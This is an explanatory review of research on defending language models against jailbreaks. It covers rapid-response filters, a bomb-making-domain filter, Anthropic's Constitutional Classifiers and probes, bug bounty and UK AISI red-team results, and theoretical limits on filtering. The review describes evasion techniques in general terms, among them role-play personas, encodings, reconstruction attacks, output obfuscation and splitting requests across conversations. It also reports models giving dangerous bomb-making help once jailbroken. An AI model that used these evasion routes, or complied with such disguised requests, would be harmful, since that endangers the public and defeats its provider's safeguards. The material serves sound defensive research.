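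In the main result, the fine-tuned filter had learned from one observed example of each jailbreak family. That was six prompts in total, or five for GPT-4o, because one family never worked on that model.

| Test attacks | Fall in success rate | Still working, per 1,000 that worked before |
|---|---|---|
| Same families, different requests | More than 240-fold (99.6%) | About 4 |
| Altered versions of the same families | More than 15-fold (93.6%) | About 64 |

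These reductions are very large for so few examples, but the "unseen" attacks were new variants of families the filter had been trained on. Encoded requests used a different code, and nested requests used a different kind of surrounding task. The team never tested the filter on a family left out of training, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure how well it would handle a technique unlike anything in its training data.

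The test of false alarms was also fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from a public collection of real chats, after moderation tools had removed inappropriate ones, and the training set drew on the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the low refusal rate. Violent but legitimate prompts, such as a novelist's, would be harder to judge, but the moderation tools probably removed many of them.

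### A persona rewritten after the update

None of the six families consists of personas like DAN, although the instructions to change behaviour come close. The two tests still roughly match what people do after a provider blocks a persona. Some reuse the old framing with another request, which resembles the test on familiar attacks. Others rewrite the framing, which is closer to the test on altered attacks, where about 16 times as many succeeded.

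The difference matters most to people who keep trying. Suppose that a persona worked half the time before the update, and that the benchmark's reductions apply to it. A copied version would now work in 0.2% of attempts and a rewritten one in 3.2%. If q is the success rate of one attempt and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Someone copying the old persona would need 347 attempts for an even chance of success, and someone rewriting it would need 22. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real attempts are not. People learn from what the filter blocks, which shortens the search, while a filter that detects the idea behind a persona might block every version of it. Even so, a filter can block nearly all the old prompts its provider replays and still be bypassed by someone who spends an afternoon rewriting them.

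The 15-fold reduction may also overstate the filter's effectiveness, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance and did not revise the attacks in response to what the retrained filter blocked. They warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing how far a persona must be rewritten before a filter stops recognising it. For each of five types of jailbreak, they trained a classifier on all the others and tested it on the one left out. They used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and mostly the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected in 2023.

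The classifier caught 96% of role-play jailbreaks without having trained on that type. It also caught every prompt in two types that tell the model it has special powers or privileges, and 92% of "ethical appeals", which argue that breaking the rules is morally right. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to similar types that remained in the training data, and the 92% to how much ethical appeals differ from the other types.

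This evidence suggests that a filter can catch a new persona without an update if the persona shares enough with older jailbreaks. For example, jailbreak prompts in the data tended to mention OpenAI, which is a useful clue, but that clue won't help a filter catch a persona that leaves the company out.

The 96% is probably too high, though. Automatic classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the type labels, and one prompt could belong to several types, so some role-play prompts probably stayed in the training data. As with the weekly self-training, the people who wrote these prompts were also trying to get past ChatGPT, not this classifier.

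### A filter for one forbidden subject

A provider might hope to avoid the problem by limiting its filter to a single subject. The filter would then have to separate harmful from harmless text only in that subject, rather than across fiction, medicine, law and many other subjects. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, a month after *Rapid Response*. The two papers share three authors.

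The researchers tried only to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb. They counted an answer as a failure only if it went well beyond an encyclopaedia's description and gave enough accurate detail for a novice to build a lethal device. They judged the answers themselves. If they had used an automatic judge, a provider could have installed the same judge as its filter and scored perfectly by definition.

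Wang and colleagues counted a filter as breached if catching every successful jailbreak meant also refusing more than 5% of ordinary requests. By this measure, each of the five existing filters they tested failed against at least one kind of attack. The filters handled 321 known bomb-making jailbreaks well but failed when attacks were new or tailored to them.

The team saw the same thing when it used 3,725 jailbreaks to train GPT-3.5 itself to refuse. Three versions trained this way resisted the known jailbreaks, as well as automatically rewritten prompts, which resembled the training data. But when the researchers tried a question they had written by hand, in ordinary language and without any persona, the three versions gave dangerous help in 10%, 50% and 60% of attempts. This result concerns a chat model's refusals rather than a separate filter, but the training examples left the same kind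 of gap.

Their own filter used GPT-4o to read the prompt and answer together and work through a checklist. It refused only 0.12% of ordinary requests. In a public challenge, six of more than 3,000 attempts got past it, and the team used those six to improve the filter's instructions. The finished filter still consistently missed one of the 321 known jailbreaks. Because it gave a yes or no instead of a score, the team couldn't lower a threshold to catch it.

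That failure looks repairable. The existing filters caught the same prompt, and Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning would help their filter catch it too. The weakness they found in another filter based on GPT-4o would be harder to repair. That filter withstood the hand-written question and the automatically rewritten prompts, but failed completely against text written to mislead the filter itself. They attribute this to its greater capability, which improved its judgement but also introduced a new vulnerability.

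The researchers gave attackers more access than a provider normally would, including the filters' instructions, so some of these breaches would be harder to achieve against a commercial service. The public challenge had a more encouraging result, with about one in 500 attempts succeeding. A narrow subject made successful attacks rare and false alarms even rarer. Some attacks still succeeded, though, and one good answer about bomb-making may be all an attacker needs, so repairing the filter quickly afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking the attack.

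### Into production at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues and describes training filters on generated variants as one way to fix a jailbreak within days or weeks. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, where Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Peng and colleagues thought a fast repair could work against this kind of misuse.

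Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test than the original benchmark. The company took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written against an earlier filter and split them by date. Retraining the filter on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The later prompts contained changes the testers had made over time, rather than alterations chosen by the researchers. But the testers had never faced the retrained filter, so they could not adapt to it.

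Creating a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, and testing it took one to two hours. Deployment could add days, and Anthropic said adjusting its filters usually took one to ten days. It expected to need weeks or months, and perhaps a new kind of defence, for attacks that exposed a more basic weakness.

Anthropic also estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each one stayed usable for five days, that would allow a new one every 25 to 50 days. The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, which Anthropic considered a less likely danger. To learn of jailbreaks sooner, the company offered rewards of up to $26,000 and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets.

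Some later systems automate more of this work. *DARWIN* trains its filter on attacks from an automated attacker that keeps developing new ones, and catches 95.0% of harmful items on average across nine benchmarks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects knowledge about attacks, refines it from feedback, and detects 93.9% of attacks across more than ten families. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes automated updates to a filter already in production. Learning from real attacks also carries a risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can feed misleading examples into a pipeline that learns from their text, making the new filter block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks.

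An honest update can also cause false alarms. After Anthropic's retraining, the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are far closer to the forbidden subject than ordinary chats, so a filter could keep its overall refusal rate steady and still block more questions from biologists. Anthropic believed it could probably correct this by generating more examples of advanced but harmless biology and training the filter on them.

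## 2025 to early 2026: filters trained from written rules

A provider that retrains its filter on observed attacks, as in *Rapid Response*, has to wait until somebody finds an attack. In January 2025, Anthropic published a method for training a filter before then, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote rules about what to block and what to allow, and had language models turn the rules into training examples. The filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers learned to use the gap this left, and a successor in January 2026 closed much of it.

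### From rules to a filter

The method has five steps:

1. Staff write the constitution, which lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In the rules on chemical weapons, the first list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the second includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests of every kind on both lists, and then answers to them. Another model throws out any accidental refusals.
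3. The team varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes all at once. A language model also receives descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The team adds harmless requests from contractors, to keep false alarms down.
5. It trains two filters, one for prompts and one for answers. Both start out as ordinary language models.

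Sharma and colleagues call the list of allowed content essential for limiting wrong refusals.

For personas, the third step matters most. The rules describe subjects, and people can put any subject inside a persona. Because the team varied both harmful and harmless examples, both should appear in similar framings during training, so the filter has to classify them by the request rather than the framing. The paper doesn't test this for personas specifically, but adding more kinds of variation generally helped the filters catch kinds of jailbreaks left out of training. More training data and larger filters also helped.

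### Scoring an answer as it appears

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the complete answer would delay every user. Instead, the output filter updates a score after each token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

In training, the filter learns to minimise

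loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p(t) is the filter's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The team keeps it, with weight λ, to keep the filter from fitting its examples too closely.

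The system can't reverse a decision to stop, so in use the highest score so far determines whether it stops. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable because the filter then learns only from the highest-scoring token. The team began by training on the score at each token and gradually shifted to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

The output filter never receives the prompt, which helps against personas because the long story that might dilute the harmful content isn't there. But a user can ask the chat model to answer in coded language that the output filter can't interpret. The team therefore trained the input filter to block prompts that try to set up coded communication.

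### Updating by rewriting the rules

To make the filter cover something new, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains. Sharma and colleagues used this process to replace rules about all four kinds of weapon with rules about chemical weapons only. In the same round they reduced false alarms, partly by greatly expanding the list of allowed content. They also report adapting the filters quickly whenever they noticed a weakness during development, without collecting data by hand.

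Editing the rules works better for a new subject than for a new framing. If somebody finds a persona that gets past the filter on a subject the rules already cover, the rules are still correct, and a stricter rule might only add false alarms. The training examples lack the attack's style, so the team has to add the technique to the variations in the third step or generate variants from the attack itself. It can do neither until it knows about the technique. The paper therefore recommends combining these filters with rapid response and monitoring for new jailbreaks.

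### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested the method through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 per report for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. The team estimates from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so it reports the total as "over 3,000" hours.

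An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as a model without safeguards would on a checklist of harmful details. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports.

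Participants tried role-play and DAN-style templates, encodings, and conversations that escalated gradually. The best reports mostly relied on rewording the questions to sound harmless or on drawing out very long answers that scored points through volume. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent in plain view, although these work on models without such filters. One report looked universal at first, but it had benefited from a software error that retraining would not have fixed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer.

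To see which defence did the work, the team replayed a random tenth of the prompts against different combinations.

| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the undefended model gave few useful answers, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filters. Still, nearly all the protection came from the filters.

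This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it for ordinary use. Its good result shows what a filter can do when it is free to refuse many harmless requests.

The paper's better-known figures come from a later version, which used smaller filters and the rules on chemical weapons. This version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the chat model alone. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

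Bug bounty participants never attacked this version. The team tested it on thousands of generated jailbreak attempts using techniques and variations kept out of training, a harder test of new techniques than the one in *Rapid Response*. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give about an even chance of at least one harmful answer. Getting all ten answers with one technique was much harder, and none of the variations tested succeeded.

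### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two had answers to all eight questions but no single technique that met the contest's definition. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

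Role-play was among the most successful strategies, often through the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Others included encodings, harmless substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection, which hides instructions inside other text. Role-play still helped attackers despite training on many styles of jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't say how often it worked alone. Anthropic mentions encodings as the way around the output filter, so role-play may have done more to get the chat model to comply.

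The two tests took roughly similar effort, but only the second produced a universal jailbreak. The prototype's extreme strictness probably explains some of the difference. Participants in the challenge could also use an automatic grader to check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged all week, so the challenge measured how long a fixed filter would last. In normal use, the company could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filters and retrained the filters on what it found.

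### Harm that shows only in the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. In reconstruction attacks, people split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text and have the chat model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, they get the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. An input filter may miss such a prompt, and an output filter may miss the answer because the explanation of the disguise is in the prompt.

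These tricks also make the chat model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may get flawed instructions. But the wide gap between the two results suggested that other attacks could get past the filter with a smaller loss of capability.

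Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, as an input filter does, and then keeps checking the answer in small batches with the whole conversation in view. Scattered pieces are easier to recognise once the model starts assembling them, and a code is easier to decipher when its key is in the same text. The team's ordinary input filter worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. The drawback was that a fairly large filter now had to process every answer, so the safeguards needed 50% more computing power than before.

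The team compared the designs through another bug bounty, with eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The separate filters had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. Four of the attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

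### Two stages and a probe

Most traffic is harmless, and checking all of it with a large filter wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues next put a filter about a third the size in front of the exchange classifier, which then had to check only about 10% of traffic. This system used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier alone, although much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software.

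The small filter then accounted for some 77% of the remaining cost, since it had to read everything. The final system replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's own internal activity. The chat model computes this activity anyway as it reads and writes. At each token t, the probe calculates

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b and p(t) = σ(z(t))

where ψ(t) is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity across its layers, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. For a separate filter with 4 billion parameters, the paper estimates about 8 billion operations per token. A probe on a larger open model needs about 377,000, or roughly 21,000 times fewer.

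Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The team averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm. It also changed how much each token counted. Training labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, which is in fact harmless. The team instead gave token t the weight

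w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ), summed over all tokens s

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for little, even in a harmful exchange. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts for a lot, as it should when one alarm can end an answer.

On a fixed collection of about 7,000 past attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, nearly as few as the large filter, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. When the probe flags an exchange, the system bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the filter's.

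Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that it is harder for an attacker to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. Experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues give some reason to hope that this applies to personas, because the small models they studied still showed an internal signal of harm when a harmful request was framed as role-play. But that signal had faded by the time the answer began, and Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for personas. The people who wrote the 7,000 attacks were not trying to fool a probe, so the strongest evidence comes from the live tests of the complete system.

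| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries in the test | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing power needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work, and no attack got answers to all eight questions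 with even half the detail an undefended model gives.

The cost saving is clear, but the evidence for better security is weaker. If the final system were as easy to break as the separate filters, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the discoveries are independent. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate filters. This is better evidence that checking the whole exchange helps, though the comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between tests.

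Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop doesn't come from the exchange classifier or the probe, because even the separate filters refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer tests.

### What the bug bounties missed

Bug bounty participants have limited time and mostly work by hand. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

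Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that attacks AI companies' safeguards by agreement with them, provides a stronger test. Its February 2026 paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against filters from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack still usually got past the company's latest deployed filter on three successive models, with little loss in answer quality. The same filter blocked nearly all attempts with most of the other jailbreaks tested.

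So a filter can be very good at stopping what most people try and still fail against a few experts. The total number of hours spent on a bug bounty is weak evidence of how well a filter resists experts, because a thousand hours of amateur attempts may never include the approach a specialist would try first.

### Hours needed to break a safeguard

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an already public technique. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

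The report doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, and the comparison can't show what one company's updates achieved. The institute does credit added layers such as Constitutional Classifiers, better refusal training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Greater capability alone did not make models much safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

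Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who play the attackers), calls the hours needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, he said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Times also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. The attackers also improve with practice, so the same number of hours may indicate a stronger safeguard in a later test than in an earlier one.

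The newest figure is for cybersecurity. In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The difference from the seven hours in the earlier report is not a decline, because the two figures cover different subjects. Hacking requests are harder to sort, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

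The institute tested the next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds before release and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this, citing OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

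### Whether a higher cost is a success

A filter that takes seven hours to break instead of 10 minutes is better, but how much better depends on who is attacking it. Most people who try a jailbreak copy one they found online and have no attack of their own to use when it stops working. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack. Against people who copy jailbreaks, the improvement may be close to a complete defence.

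A group that plans to spend months on a biological weapon would lose little if a filter delayed it by a working day. To hinder such a group, the filter has to make the answers less useful or keep interrupting the work. In a simple model of this, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps in a process, the best result in their first bug bounty, and only partial help with the others. If a ten-step process needed a detailed answer at every step, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But independence is doubtful, because an attacker can retry a failed question or look the answer up elsewhere, and a truly universal jailbreak would answer every step.

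How long a jailbreak remains usable matters as much as how long it takes to find. If an expert needs H hours to find one and it works for D days before the provider blocks it, then

expert hours per day of access = H / D

If the provider takes five days to fix each jailbreak, a safeguard that takes 10 minutes to break requires an average of two minutes of expert work per day of access. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break requires 84 minutes. If the provider also cuts the repair time to one day, this rises to seven hours per day, roughly a full-time job. These figures assume that the provider notices the jailbreak and that each new one is as hard to find as the last. A jailbreak may last much longer if the attacker keeps it private. Sharing it spreads the work over many users but also makes it easier for the provider to find.

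Faster repair helps less in cybersecurity, where a single day of access might be enough to find and exploit a flaw, and against automated attacks, which attackers can rerun after each update. UK AISI therefore advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect that somebody is testing it thousands of times. UK AISI's researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, but it expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

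UK AISI argues more modestly that strong filters on the leading models give governments and other organisations time to prepare before the models' abilities become cheap and widely available. Filters can't prevent that spread, because as the cost of building a model of given ability falls, others will eventually offer the same abilities without safeguards.

That time depends on the other leading models being hard to break as well, because an attacker who can get what they need from any of them has no reason to pay more to break the hardest one. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both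 be jailbroken for less, and the most expensive model to break cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

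## Theory up to 2025: can a small filter judge what a large model understands?

An attacker will spend $14,000 or seven hours on a jailbreak only if the answers are worth more than that. Researchers applied this reasoning to spam filters almost two decades before ChatGPT, and it explains a good deal about what an update can achieve. Researchers later studied whether every filter must miss some prompts or answers, however often its provider updates it.

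### The contest as a game

Spam filters that scored words worked well at first. Then spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and whenever the filters caught up, the spammers found new tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game in which each player has costs and gains.

Applied to jailbreaks, the provider moves first and picks a filter. It loses something for each harmful request it misses and for each harmless one it blocks. The attacker then picks the cheapest wording that works. If c(w) is the cost of a wording w and v is the value of the answer, the attacker looks for

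the smallest c(w) among the wordings w that the filter allows and that still get the help

and goes ahead only if that cost is below v. The requirement to "still get the help" rules out many disguises. A spammer can't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product, and a jailbreaker can't disguise a request so much that the chat model refuses or misunderstands it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks an email if the total is too high. Their spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and lost one point for each word added or replaced, so changing up to 20 words was worthwhile. In one version, the deduction was per letter instead. The table shows how many of 481 spam emails the filter missed when blocking a legitimate email counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam.

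| What the spammer could do | Missed before any disguise | Missed after the disguise | Missed after the filter adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

The filter didn't adapt by collecting disguised emails and learning from them. It worked out what a rational spammer would do. For each email x′, it added up the probabilities of all the spam emails that such a spammer would have turned into x′:

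P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x that the spammer would disguise as x′

This cancelled all of the effect of added words but only about three quarters of the effect of synonyms. Synonyms are closer to a reworded persona, because they keep the meaning and remove the words the filter relies on. The filter was also given information that no AI provider has: exactly which changes the spammer could make and what each would cost.

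Adapting the filter even reduced false alarms, from two to one or none among 2,412 legitimate emails. A rational spammer wouldn't send spam that the old filter caught, so the new filter could treat emails the old one would have caught as probably innocent. A provider can't safely make the same assumption about jailbreaks, because many people keep copying old ones.

The researchers also let the spammers and the filter keep responding to each other in the version with added words. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels because each new model learned only from the latest emails. Once spammers had overused an innocent word, the filter stopped treating it as evidence that an email was legitimate, so spammers dropped it. The next model then learned from emails in which spammers no longer used the word, which made it useful to them again. A provider should be able to avoid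 this particular cycle by keeping old jailbreaks in the training data, as Piet and colleagues did in their weekly retraining.

The spammer in these experiments knew the filter perfectly, which is unrealistic. Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to get past them. Those filters add up evidence much as the one above does. Filters built on language models are more complicated, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but anyone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot also learns something from each blocked attempt.

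### When an update raises the price but not enough

Suppose a persona prompt scores 6 points above a filter's threshold, and each hour of rewriting lowers its score by 2 points. The attacker is willing to spend up to 20 hours to get the answer. Getting past the filter takes 3 hours, which is 17 hours less than the attacker's limit.

The provider then retrains the filter on many rewritten personas, and an hour of rewriting now lowers the score by only half a point. The attack takes 12 hours, four times as long as before, but the attacker's net gain is still 8 hours, so there is reason to continue.

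To make the attack unprofitable, the provider could train the filter until an hour of rewriting gained no more than 0.3 points. Or it could lower the threshold by 4 points. The attack would then take 20 hours, but the filter would also block every harmless prompt that scores between the new threshold and the old one.

Somebody who would spend only 5 hours on the answer, however, gives up after the first update.

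The spam model leaves out one thing that matters a great deal for jailbreaks. Its spammer pays for every disguised email separately, but people can reuse a jailbreak's framing. If a framing costs c to find and then works for n requests worth v each,

profit = n × v − c

A framing that takes 30 hours to find isn't worth the effort for one answer worth 20 hours, but it is for two. A universal jailbreak that many people share can therefore be worth a very long search, unless the provider blocks it quickly and so keeps the number of answers, n, small.

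### Deciding from the text alone

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that sometimes no filter can tell harmful text from harmless text, though everything above assumes that a better one could.

Chat models write code, and a provider may want to block any program that behaves like malware. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly judge whether every possible program behaves like malware.

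Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter, because a provider that can't tell whether a program is malware can block it anyway and accept the false alarms. The theorem has little to do with most persona prompts, which are plain-language requests for plain-language explanations.

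Their next argument does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose that a user can ask the model to write its answer in any reversible code, and that the filter checks only the answer. Every innocent answer then stands for a forbidden one in some code. If the filter must block any text that the reader could decode into something forbidden, and it has no information about which codes the reader knows, its only consistent options are to allow every answer or block every answer.

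This argument assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes and that the filter sees only the answer. The models of 2023 often couldn't apply such codes reliably, but Glukhov and colleagues expected that tools for running programs would change that, and models now commonly have such tools. The second assumption held for the output filter in Anthropic's first system but doesn't hold for an exchange classifier. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that combine prompt and answer, and that they didn't consider filters that read a model's internal activity.

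### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a filter that classified every text correctly could miss harm that lies in no single text. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malicious software made of functions that are each common in ordinary programs. A user could request the functions in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. In symbols, the forbidden whole is

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

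where each e is a harmless part and S is the plan for combining them. The filter checks each part separately and never receives S.

This argument applies more directly to deployed systems than the paper's others do. An exchange classifier covers a whole conversation, but the parts of a program may come from several conversations, and each function may have thousands of legitimate users. Retraining the filter on such requests would mostly train it to block ordinary programming.

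However, the attacker has to know the plan. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model can safely provide every letter of the alphabet, because anyone who knows how to arrange the letters into a forbidden text already has the text. This method helps an expert who lacks a few components a lot, but it helps a novice who doesn't know which components to ask for much less, unless the model also supplies the plan.

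In the most extreme case Glukhov and colleagues consider, a system that permits only two answers still leaks one bit of forbidden text per conversation. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, which a provider that monitors accounts would almost certainly notice. They therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring as well as filters. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) extends this idea by limiting how much forbidden information a model's answers may reveal, which provides a guarantee but makes the model less useful.

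### A filter with less computing power than the model

Filters usually need far less computing power than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference alone guarantees that some harmful prompts get through. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

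Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The best-known kind requires a long chain of squarings, which cryptographers believe nobody can shorten without a secret pair of prime numbers. The published version also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved either assumption, but both are standard in cryptography.

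The theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts and has no access to the model's internals. Take any chat model M and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts. Then there exist a modified model M′ and a source of disguised harmful prompts with these properties:

1. A disguised prompt gets almost exactly the answers from M′ that M would give to the harmful prompt underneath.
2. M′ responds to nearly all ordinary prompts just as M does.
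3. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones, except with a very small advantage over guessing.

The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

"Much faster" has a precise meaning. If the model takes t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose that t is a trillion and ε is one half. The theorem then covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter that takes a hundredth as many steps as the model would take ten billion, which is well outside that range. (The theorem describes what happens as t grows, so one pair of numbers is only an illustration.)

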